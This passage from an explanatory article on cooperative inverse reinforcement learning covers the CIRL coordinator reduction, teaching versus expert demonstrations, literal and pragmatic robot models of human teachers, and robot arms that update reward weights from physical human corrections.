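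The person gains from the arm's learning too, because the second cup counts towards their score. Suppose the person knows that the arm will copy their route. Someone who wants to avoid the laptop compares a total of 4 for the detour (2 from each cup) with 0 for the direct route. With β still at 1, the chance that they go direct by mistake falls from 12% to under 2%. For someone who wants the shortest path, the chance of a misleading detour falls from 27% to 12%. The average reward from the arm's cup rises from 1.04 to about 1.21.

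Fisac and colleagues model people this way. Their human is still Boltzmann-rational, but the value of each action also depends on what the robot will do after updating its belief. In the coffee example, the person teaches by taking more care over a route they prefer anyway. Teaching can also require a sacrifice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some games the human does best by choosing an action with a lower immediate reward because the robot learns more from it.

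### Planning for two players as one

The person's best route depends on what the arm will conclude from it. That depends on how the arm thinks the person chose, which depends on what the arm thinks the person expects it to conclude, and so on without end. Such regresses are common in games whose players know different things, and they make planning very hard. The general cooperative problem is a *decentralised POMDP*, in which each player makes private observations and must track what the others may believe. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that this is why algorithms for the general problem need time that grows doubly exponentially.

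A CIRL game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. Both players see everything that happens after that. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper uses this to replace the two players with one imaginary *coordinator*, a construction due to Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis. The coordinator sees only what both players see, so it doesn't see θ. At each timestep it gives the robot an action and gives the human a *decision rule*, which specifies an action for every possible θ. The human then takes the action specified for their own θ.

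With two goals and two routes, the coordinator has four rules to choose from. It can tell the human to always take the detour or to always go direct, but then the human's trip reveals nothing about θ. It can tell them to take the detour if they want to avoid the laptop and go direct otherwise, which reveals θ completely. The reverse rule also reveals θ completely, but the human then earns nothing from their own cup.

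The coordinator's task is an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the observations are the human's actions. There are |S|·|Θ| hidden states, so a world with 100 states and two possible goals has 200. In a general decentralised POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private observations. If the arm had a sensor that only it could read, with two possible readings at each timestep, there would be about a million possible sensor histories after 20 timesteps.

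The proof shows that the coordinator can earn exactly what the two players can. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies by issuing the robot's next action and turning the human's policy into a rule. Conversely, the players can reproduce what the coordinator does, because it relies only on what both of them see, so each can work out its instructions and carry out their own part. Another reviewer of the submission from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this step was wrong or at least unclear, because the coordinator's instructions include a rule for the human that the robot cannot follow. In the fuller proof in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the robot doesn't need to follow that rule, because it simulates the coordinator and executes only the action meant for the robot. It can still use the rule to interpret the human's actions.

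The reduced problem can still be very large, because the number of decision rules grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. The coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| actions. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) describe a kitchen where the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. At each timestep, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomato, or do nothing. Two recipes give 16 rules and 64 coordinator actions. Ten recipes would give more than four million coordinator actions. Malik and colleagues found a way to plan without going through all the rules, but even ordinary POMDPs are hard to solve.

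In the standard theory of POMDPs, an optimal policy needs only the current belief about the hidden state. Both players in a CIRL game see s, and the robot is uncertain only about θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore has the robot act on just the current state and its belief, and the human on those two and θ. The robot's belief is a *sufficient statistic*, so the robot can forget the rest of the history without losing any reward. Suppose a person who ignores the arm takes the detour once and the direct route once. A belief that began at 0.30 ends at about 0.19 in either order, so the arm doesn't have to remember which trip came first.

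The human can also calculate this belief, because it follows from P₀, the human's policy and events that both players saw. This ends the regress, but only if the human has the right prior. Suppose the person thinks the arm started at 0.3, but it started at 0.1. They take one detour, expect the arm's belief to rise to 0.58, and assume that this is enough. The belief rises only to 0.27, and the arm carries the second cup over the laptop.

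Laidlaw and colleagues use a simpler human policy that depends only on the state and θ, and they cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But the corollary only covers policies that also depend on the robot's belief. If the human's policy didn't depend on that belief, a person in a given state would act the same way whether or not the robot already knew θ.

### What the players must agree on first

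An optimal pair of policies is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that finding such a pair does not solve the practical problem, because the reduction treats both players as if someone could program them to follow one plan, an assumption the researchers called "clearly infeasible in reality". They thought the plan might still help train people to be better teachers, and they left the coordination problem to later work.

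A shared reward doesn't remove this problem. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. The obvious code is to press red for red and blue for blue. The opposite code works just as well if both the person and the robot expect it, and then neither has a reason to change. If the person uses one code and the robot the other, the robot brings the wrong object every time.

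Players can also get stuck in a poor equilibrium, as Hadfield-Menell shows in the thesis. In the example, a human demonstrates in a grid world without lava, and the robot later has to choose between a region with lava and one without. The human is equally likely to be either of two kinds, which differ only in that one likes lava as much as the other dislikes it. Several demonstration routes are equally good for both kinds. If the human picks among these at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess, yet neither player can do better by changing their behaviour alone. If they have agreed that one of these routes means the human likes lava and another means the human dislikes it, the robot always chooses correctly, and the human's route is just as good as before. The choice of which route has which meaning is arbitrary.

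People often settle such ties without discussion by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac base the focal point on what a person would do alone. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human wants one of two shapes. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Someone building the second shape alone could place either block first, but someone building the first shape must start at the side. A side block is therefore some evidence for the first shape. A person who knows this will start with the top block when they want the second shape, and a robot that knows the person reasons this way can confidently infer the shape from either move. Both players can work out this code separately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives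 an optimal pair of policies, but only in games where every goal has its own signal and the human loses no reward by signaling.

Players might also arrive at a code through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds. In each round the human sees a θ, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds. The human works out a plan for both players but rarely changes it, which gives the assistant time to find the right responses by trial and error. In the long run the two earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The players learn faster if they start with a shared table that translates sequences of human actions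 into assistant policies.

That result is encouraging because the players never plan together, but it depends on two conditions that may not hold when a robot helps a person. The assistant sees the reward after every round, which the robot in the 2016 game does not. The human also has to follow a particular learning algorithm, which people may not do.

### Corrections in the game and in experiments

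A correction is an ordinary human action in this game, so it needs no special rule. If the arm starts to move across the laptop and the person pushes it, the push is the human's action in that timestep. Both players see the push, the robot updates its belief about θ, and its policy already specifies what to do in the new state with the new belief. The person can then push again or leave the arm alone, and either response is further evidence about θ.

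Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test such an exchange. In their simulated experiments, the human first gave a demonstration, and the robot then acted alone with nobody able to correct it.

Fisac and colleagues simulated players who respond to each other throughout a task. In their kitchen example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes she is ignoring its beliefs fails to work out what she wants. A robot that expects her to correct a misunderstanding infers that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, and it helps her finish the soup.

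Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the design. In one of their examples, the assistant makes the walls too tall. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the others.

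## Why a good teacher does not simply do the task well

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the name *demonstration by expert* for the usual assumption that the person does the task efficiently and ignores the robot. They proved that demonstrating this way can be a mistake even when the person knows exactly how the robot learns. Their proof uses a version of the CIRL game with a learning phase, in which the person and the robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone.

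### Paperclips and staples

In their example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The robot sees what the human makes and learns nothing else about θ.

Once the robot is on its own, its belief no longer changes. Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper states that its best policy is then to act as if the mean of its belief were the true θ. This follows from Ramachandran and Amir's result about average rewards, which requires a fixed belief. If the mean is m, the expected value is 90(1 − m) for 90 staples, 90m for 90 paperclips, and 50 for the mixed batch for any m. The robot therefore makes the mixed batch only when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

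An expert with θ below 0.5 makes two staples, and an expert with θ above 0.5 makes two paperclips. At exactly 0.5 all three choices are worth the same, and in the example the expert then makes one of each. A robot that expects an expert responds like this:

| Human makes | Robot's belief about θ | Robot makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | Between 0 and 0.5, mean 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
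| 1 of each | Exactly 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | Between 0.5 and 1, mean 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

A human with θ = 0.49 likes staples slightly more than paperclips. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert makes two staples. The robot can't distinguish this person from someone who has no use for paperclips, so it then makes 90 staples, worth 45.90, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 at first but gains 4.10 later.

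The same comparison gives the best choice for every θ. Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446. It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554. A teacher therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, while an expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Theorem 3 shows that in some games, the best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is not to give an expert demonstration.

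The robot in the table misreads this teacher slightly, since it infers from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5. The error does no harm here, because a robot that accounted for the teaching would infer that θ was somewhere in the interval, whose mean is also 0.5, and would make the same 50 of each. Teaching adds little on average. Over all values of θ, the expert's total averages 69 and the teacher's about 69.3, because only people near the middle benefit, though their gain can be almost 5.

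A conference reviewer of the submission from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different abilities, and in this game it does. If the robot could also make only two items, someone with θ = 0.49 would make two staples and the robot would copy them, for a total reward of 2.04, compared with 2.00 if both made one of each item. More generally, if both choose once from the same options and the reward is linear in θ, a robot that copies an expert always does the right thing, so there is nothing to gain by teaching. But the theorem is only that teaching helps in some games, and a robot often differs from its teacher in what it can do or where it has to do it.

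### Choosing a route that teaches

In a second example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human and the robot can make the same moves but start in different places. The human starts in the middle of a grid and moves across it for the first half of the time. The robot then starts from a random square and moves by itself. The reward of each square depends on how close it is to several known points. Each point supplies one feature, with a weight between −1 and 1, and the robot infers these weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

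An expert goes straight to the best square and stays there. From this the robot learns where that square is and little else, which helps little if the robot starts at the other end of the map. In the researchers' example, the map has two areas of high reward, and a teacher visits both.

To find such a route, they chose the route τ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

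The first term is the reward the human collects along the way. In the second, φ(τ) is the route's feature totals, and φ_θ is the average totals the robot would expect from someone with reward parameters θ. The robot infers θ by matching totals, so a route whose totals are close to φ_θ lets it infer θ roughly correctly. The constant η sets how much reward the human will give up to bring the totals closer to φ_θ. An expert's totals usually differ from φ_θ, because the robot expects a range of good routes, some of which spend time in the second-best area, and the single best route never goes there. The rule is an approximation, since ideally it would penalise the regret that a route leads to, but that takes much longer to compute.

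The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights for each condition, with either 3 or 10 features, and compared teaching routes with expert routes for the same weights. They used three measures: the robot's regret, the difference between the routes predicted by the inferred and the true reward, and the distance between the two lists of rewards. Teaching did better on all three, by margins far too large to be due to chance. The measures were only loosely related to each other, so their agreement is some extra evidence that teaching helps. On the last two, teaching helped more with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers took as a sign that fewer parameters are easier to teach.

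Both players were simulated, and the teacher knew which algorithm the robot used. Another reviewer of the work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wondered whether teaching did better only because the robot saw a single demonstration. The single demonstration probably explains part of the gap. Repeating the expert's route from the middle of the map would add little, but expert routes from several starting points would cover more of the map, even if the expert wasn't trying to teach.

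The teacher's success also depended on β, which measures how reliable the robot expects the human to be. A robot that assumes β = 0 learns nothing from any route. If it assumes a very high β, it expects the human to take the single best route, and because many different θ have the same best route, the teacher cannot show the robot which θ is right. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately reliable human.

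Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a similar effect when they varied the person's actual behaviour. They simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, such as optimism, short-sightedness and random error, in small random environments. Seven of the eight, at some strength, gave the robot more information about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. In their driving example, a driver who plans well ahead makes the same manoeuvre whether or not they like to go fast, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right only if they like speed. The robot can therefore infer the short-sighted driver's preference from the bad decision.

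The robot gets this benefit when it knows which bias the person has. In these simulations, when the robot mistook a systematic bias for random error, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior belief.

### How people demonstrate when they mean to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would give demonstrations meant to teach quickly, even if these earned less reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, had already looked for such behaviour in people. In one experiment, about 60 online participants moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, and others had to show a partner where it was. Any route would eventually have revealed the goal, but the people who were showing it preferred routes that pointed to one goal early on. When such a route was available,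 they took it an average of 1.8 times out of 3, compared with about once in 3 for the others.

A second experiment, with another 60 people, used a reward that was harder to convey. The goal was worth 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points. One group played for their own points. The other group also earned whatever a second person would score on a different grid after watching them. These teachers made detours over safe colours and walked back and forth between them, making 1.4 return visits to squares on average, compared with 0.1 in the first group. Extra steps lost no points, so the two groups scored about the same for themselves. Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumed nobody was teaching, and it recovered the true reward better from the teachers' routes.

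People are worse at teaching a learner that works differently from themselves. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, studied imitation learning, in which a robot copies movements without inferring a reward. They began with scripted demonstrations in simulation, all of which completed the task. A robot trained on 30 demonstrations of grasping succeeded 88% of the time when the demonstrations shared the same path, grip angle and timing, but at most 10% of the time when any one of the three varied.

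Twenty novices then taught a real robot arm. Ten practised with visual cues for path, grip and speed, and ten practised without them. All 20 later gave new demonstrations without cues. Robots taught by the group that had practised with cues lifted a block in 75% of attempts, compared with 15% for the other group. Two months later, with no further practice, the group that had used cues still did better at teaching new tasks. On five kinds of fruit, their robots averaged 85%, compared with 46% for the other group.

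Those novices had to learn nearly the opposite of what worked on the coloured tiles. A robot that copies movements needs demonstrations that resemble each other, whereas one that infers a reward learns most from a route that rules out other rewards, which may be an indirect one. A good demonstration therefore depends on what the person believes about the robot, which in turn needs a model of the person to interpret the demonstration well.

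### Reasoning about each other, level by level

The simplest way to model these beliefs is to build them up one at a time. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example in which a person shows a robot whether it may walk on the grass, while the pavement is always allowed. Suppose both routes are equally quick, people make no mistakes, and the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed. The person then takes the pavement.

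| Level | Player | How they reason | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Literal human | Does the task as if alone | Takes either way equally often if grass is allowed, and the pavement if it isn't |
| 1 | Literal robot | Assumes a literal human | After seeing the pavement, believes with probability 2/3 that grass is forbidden |
| 2 | Pedagogic human | Anticipates the literal robot's conclusions | Always takes the grass if it is allowed |
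| 3 | Pragmatic robot | Assumes a pedagogic human | After seeing the pavement, is certain that grass is forbidden |

The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who could have walked on the grass would have done so to show that it was fine. People interpret speech in the same way. If a friend says that some of the guests have arrived, most people conclude that the others haven't, although the sentence doesn't strictly imply this.

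In principle the levels continue without end. Fisac and colleagues avoided this by looking for a *fixed point*, a way for the human to choose actions and a way for the robot to interpret them that are each correct given the other. They computed one for a simulated kitchen with four recipes in which only the robot could do some of the steps. With β = 5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal human and literal robot. With β = 1, when the human made many mistakes, the figures were 29% and 24%. The simulated human behaved exactly as the robot assumed, so the results show what a matched pair can achieve but not what happens when the robot is wrong about the person.

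### A limit on literal interpretation

The 2/3 in the table is as high as the literal robot's belief can go. Let b be its prior probability that grass is forbidden. Someone who may not use the grass always takes the pavement, and someone who may use it takes the pavement half the time, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an *inference ceiling*. It appears whenever every action that suits one goal also suits another. Assuming a more reliable human doesn't raise the ceiling, because the formula already describes a human who never makes a mistake.

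The example with the two block shapes shows when this matters. The first shape still needs two blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human places one block, then the robot places the other. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 1. A literal human always starts at the side for the first shape and does so half the time for the second. After a side block, the literal robot's belief in the first shape is therefore again at most 2b/(1 + b).

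The robot adds another side block only if this belief exceeds 1/2, which requires b to be more than 1/3. Suppose b is 0.25. Then a human who wants the first shape can't get it, whichever block they place first. A side block raises the belief to only 0.40, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. A top block makes the robot certain that the human wants the second shape, so it completes that shape with a side block.

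A pedagogic human can redirect a pragmatic robot from any prior short of complete certainty, because the human has a reason to choose a different first block for each shape. Suppose the human expects the literal robot to choose its block with β = 1, and so to make occasional mistakes. That robot would spoil the second shape about 12% of the time after a top block. After a side block, it would spoil it about 40% of the time, because it still gives substantial probability to the human wanting the first shape. A human who wants the second shape therefore expects 1.76 points from starting on top and 1.20 from starting at the side. One who wants the first shape expects 0.80 from the side and −0.24 from the top. If the human never errs, a side block can therefore only mean the first shape, and the pragmatic robot adds another side block.

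The proof covers the limit of a fully rational human, and the advantage shrinks quickly as the human becomes less rational. In the same example, a side block raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the first shape to about 0.86 if the human's β is 5, to 0.55 if it is 2, and to only 0.40 if it is 1, which is no better than the literal robot's ceiling. The argument also assumes that the human imagines a robot that sometimes slips. If the literal robot never slipped, a human who wanted the second shape would get it from either first move and would have no reason to prefer the top.

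The proof covers games in which the human can signal each goal with a different action without losing reward. The paperclip game is not one of these, because the human has only three actions for infinitely many values of θ and has to give up some reward to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked the mathematics on the block example but did not test it on people.

### What happens when the robot wrongly expects a teacher

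A literal human who wants the second shape starts at the side half the time, without meaning anything by it. The pragmatic robot takes this as a clear request for the first shape and places the wrong block. With b = 0.25 and players who make no mistakes, the average rewards in the block game are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.50 | 2.00 |

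Both robots can be wrong about the human, but the pragmatic robot does worse when it is. Milli and Dragan proved this for every game in which the human and the robot share one payoff. A pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic human with a literal robot. A pedagogic human with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal human with a literal robot, because the pedagogic human changes their behaviour only in ways that help the literal robot. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot improve the result. A literal human with a pragmatic robot therefore does no better than any of the other three pairs.

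This ranking isn't enough to choose which robot to build, because the choice also depends on how many people teach. In the block game, the pragmatic robot does better on average when more than a third of people teach. Milli and Dragan therefore used the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected on the coloured tiles, and had each robot guess which of the eight possible rewards was the true one. As the theorem suggests, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot had no advantage even with the teachers. The literal robot did slightly better with them, though the difference was not significant.

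One reason may be that not everyone who tries to teach does it the way the model predicts. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

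A half-and-half mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, yet a robot that used a mixture was no better at guessing the reward. This is because predicting what someone will do, given their goal, is a different task from working out their goal from what they did. Milli and Dragan constructed a case with two goals and nine observed choices. One model assigned the observed choices four times the probability that a rival model did, but after Bayes' rule it gave the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the rival. They suggested that designers might do better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach than robots that rely on a delicate theory of teaching.

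Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied in 2026 that a pragmatic robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. The block game supports this. With the pragmatic robot, a person can get either shape by choosing the right first block, and someone whose side block was misread can start from the top next time. With the literal robot and a prior below 1/3, a person who wants the first shape will get the second whichever block they place first.

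The reply is about what people could achieve if they learned how the robot responds, but Milli and Dragan measured what people did without that chance. The participants on the coloured tiles never saw what a learner inferred from their routes, so they could not notice and correct a misunderstanding. Neither the tile data nor the block example shows whether people would adapt to a pragmatic robot quickly enough to make up for its early mistakes.

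## How a correction changes what the robot does next

When a person pushes a moving robot arm to correct it, the arm updates its estimate of what they want and changes its path. The person soon sees from the new path what the arm has inferred, and can push again if the change is wrong. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) described an arm they built to learn this way in a paper with the same title as the Robohub article. A later paper by Losey and colleagues added a fuller derivation, more simulations and a second study with volunteers.

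### Pushing against a spring

An arm under impedance control has a planned path, and at every moment its motors apply

$$u_r = K(q_r - q) + B(\dot{q}_r - \dot{q})$$

Here q is the position of the joints, q_r is their planned position, and the dots mark velocities. The stiffness K pulls the arm towards the plan like a spring, and the damping B stops it from bouncing.

Suppose the cup can only move sideways and K is 100 newtons per metre. Someone who wants the cup 20 centimetres to the left of the planned path has to hold it there with a force of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water, until the cup passes the laptop. Some other controllers make the arm stop or go limp when someone touches it, but the arm resumes the same plan once they let go.

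Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, pointed out that impedance control lets a person push the arm off its planned path but not change the plan. In their method, a push reshapes the next stretch of the planned path, and the new path rejoins the original after a fixed time. In their experiments, people used less force and moved a force-feedback device better with this method than with impedance control alone. However, the push doesn't change the arm's reward, so the arm would still cross a second laptop further along.

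Many recent robots still don't learn from pushes. *TATIC* (2026) observes that policies trained to turn camera images and verbal instructions directly into movements rarely take force as an input. A low-level controller often absorbs the push, and the robot's understanding of the task stays the same.

### One cycle of learning

The learning arm keeps the spring but lets a push change the plan. It starts with an estimate θ̂ of the reward parameters and finds the path that scores best under it:

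$$\xi_r = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \hat\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

Here ξ is a whole path from start to goal, and Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along it.

When the person pushes, the arm works out an *intended path*, its guess at the path the person would prefer. It does this by spreading the push along its own plan, much as Losey and O'Malley had done:

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

U_h contains the push at the present moment and zeros at all others. The constant μ sets how far a push of a given strength moves the path, and the matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours. Suppose a path has five points with both ends fixed, and a push moves the middle point 10 centimetres to the left. With the version of A that Losey and colleagues used, the points on either side move 5 centimetres. Without those links, only the middle point would move, leaving a spike in the intended path.

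The arm then compares the feature totals of the two paths and changes its estimate:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)]$$

A feature gains weight if its total is higher on the intended path and loses weight if its total is lower. The constant α, the learning rate, sets the size of the change.

Finally, the arm finds the best path under the new weights and follows it. It replans from the start of the route, even though it has already covered part of it. If each new plan began at the arm's current position, the spring would never stretch and the person would feel no resistance. The resistance shows them where the new plan would take the arm, and so whether they need to push again.

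### One push, two ways to learn from it

Suppose the arm is given a weight of −1 for path length and has to learn the weights of two other features, time over the laptop and height above the table. The person's true weights for these are −1 and 0, but the arm starts with 0 for both. It therefore considers only length when it chooses among four routes, and it begins with the short, low one over the laptop.

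The person pushes the cup sideways and accidentally lifts it too. On the intended path, the laptop total falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the height total rises from 0.3 to 0.5. With α = 2, the update changes the laptop weight by 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6 and the height weight by 2 × 0.2 = +0.4. Losey and colleagues call this update *all-at-once* learning.

The alternative, *one-at-a-time* learning, changes only the weight of the feature whose total changed most. Here that is the laptop feature, so its weight becomes −0.6 and the height weight stays at 0. The last three columns show the arm's estimated reward for each route.

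| Route | Length | Laptop | Height | Before the push | After all-at-once | After one-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, low | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.3 | **−0.50** | −0.62 | −0.74 |
| Straight, high | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Detour, low | 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.70 | −0.58 | **−0.70** |
| Detour, high | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.75 | **−0.51** | −0.75 |

Both arms now go around the laptop, but the all-at-once arm also carries the cup higher, because it has inferred that the person prefers it there. The person has to undo this by pushing the cup down until the height total falls by 0.2, a second push that the one-at-a-time arm doesn't need.

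One-at-a-time learning is based on the idea that people usually mean to change one thing at a given moment, even though pushing an arm with many joints changes several. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) note in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The person can still correct several features in turn, because the robot selects which feature to learn about at every timestep.

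Choosing the largest change is a rule of thumb that can pick the wrong feature. If the same push had raised the height total by 0.35 instead of 0.2, the one-at-a-time arm would have changed only the height weight, to +0.7, and then lifted the cup and carried it straight over the laptop. The all-at-once arm would have made the same mistaken change to the height weight, but it would still have gone around the laptop.

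### Where the rule comes from

In principle, the arm could use Bayes' rule and a POMDP solver to work out how to respond to a push. For a seven-jointed arm, the hidden-state problem has 14 dimensions for joint positions and velocities, plus one for each feature. Losey and colleagues cite a solver that could not exactly solve a four-dimensional toy problem within a second, but their arm has to respond as the person pushes. They therefore made three approximations.

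The first is to plan as if θ will become known at the next timestep, which researchers call the *QMDP* approximation. The arm values an action by averaging over its present belief:

$$Q_b(x, u_r) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\left[Q_\theta(x, u_r)\right]$$

where x is the arm's state, b is its belief, and the average gives each θ its probability under that belief. If the answer is about to arrive for free, the arm gains nothing by acting in order to learn. The approximation also splits the problem into two easier ones, choosing a path and updating the belief. The arm plans as though it were alone, which is partly an advantage, since it should not count on a person to move the cup for it.

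The second approximation replaces the belief about the reward parameters with its most probable value. The parameters are continuous, and the full belief is a distribution over them that has no simple formula. Because the approximation keeps only one value, the arm behaves exactly the same whether that estimate is nearly certain or very uncertain.

The third approximation is to reason about whole paths instead of single actions. The original model applies the Boltzmann formula to pushes, so the arm would have to know the long-term value of every possible push under every θ. The replacement gives a probability to each intended path:

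$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, \theta) \propto e^{\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_h) - \lambda\lVert \xi_h - \xi_r\rVert^2}$$

It says that people prefer paths with a high reward but also prefer not to move the arm far, because pushing takes effort. Turning this into a true probability requires an integral over all possible paths. A standard technique called Laplace's method estimates the integral from the paths close to the planned one, which gives

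$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, \theta) \approx e^{\,\theta\cdot[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)] - \lambda\lVert \xi_h - \xi_r\rVert^2}$$

The arm also needs a prior. Losey and colleagues use a bell curve centred on the starting estimate θ̂₀, with variance α. If the pushes are independent of each other once θ is fixed, the most probable θ after several of them is the one that maximises

$$\sum_t \theta\cdot[\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)] - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta_0\rVert^2$$

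The effort term has dropped out because it doesn't contain θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\theta = \hat\theta_0 + \alpha\sum_t [\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)]$$

which is the update rule applied once for each push. The learning rate is therefore the variance of the prior, and an arm that is less sure of its starting weights should learn more from each push.

The person's pushes determine the direction in which the weights change, but the designer still decides how far they change by choosing α. This is because the first term keeps growing as θ moves in the direction of the push, and only the prior limits how far θ moves. The cap and penalty in Ng and Russell's method similarly fixed the size of the inferred rewards.

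Two older methods, coactive learning and online maximum margin planning, use nearly the same rule, but they improve the robot's next attempt at a task instead of the attempt in progress. Because the rule works with whole paths, the arm cannot learn preferences about timing, such as a wish for it to slow down near the person. The rule also does not use the moment at which a person steps in, which *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found to be informative too.

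### What the approximations cost

Losey and colleagues compared the fast rule with a fuller solution in a simulation small enough to run both. A point robot carries a cup across a flat world and at first considers only path length. The simulated person wants the cup nearer the table. The fuller solution keeps a full belief over just two possible weights, 0 and 1, and initially assigns 1 a probability of 0.1.

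When the simulated person pushed as the model assumes, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the fuller solution and 0.62 for the fast rule. In another version, the person guided the cup back whenever it strayed too far from their preferred path. The fuller solution again had less regret, because the person corrected it at one fewer timestep. Both methods did far better than impedance control, and the researchers called the difference between them negligible by comparison.

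This test was lenient on the fast rule because α was chosen to make both methods reach the same estimate after the first push, which a designer could not do without already having the fuller solution. Both methods use the QMDP approximation, so neither robot ever acts in order to learn. The gap between 0.55 and 0.62 reflects the other two approximations, and the simulation does not measure what the arm loses by never slowing down to invite a correction.

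A second simulation compared the learning arm with one that only bent its path after each push. The simulated person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. After four corrections, the learning arm followed the preferred path by itself. The other arm needed more corrections and more total effort because each push fixed only the nearby part of the path.

A third simulation compared the all-at-once and one-at-a-time ways of learning from a push. The arm had to weigh path length, height above the table and distance from the person, and the person wanted only the height changed. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both versions behaved identically. When the person pushed imprecisely and tended to pull the cup towards their own body, they corrected the all-at-once arm during an average of 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time arm during 3.56. The all-at-once arm had wrongly learned to come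 closer to the person, who spent part of the second half of the task undoing that.

### Two studies with volunteers

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the arm with ten people from the Berkeley community who had technical backgrounds but no experience with this robot. The seven-jointed arm carried a cup in three tasks, each lasting 15 seconds. In the first it tilted the cup, in the second it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. After a practice task, everyone did each task twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm under impedance control. Each task had only one unknown weight, so the experiment could not compare learning all the weights at once with learning them one at a time.

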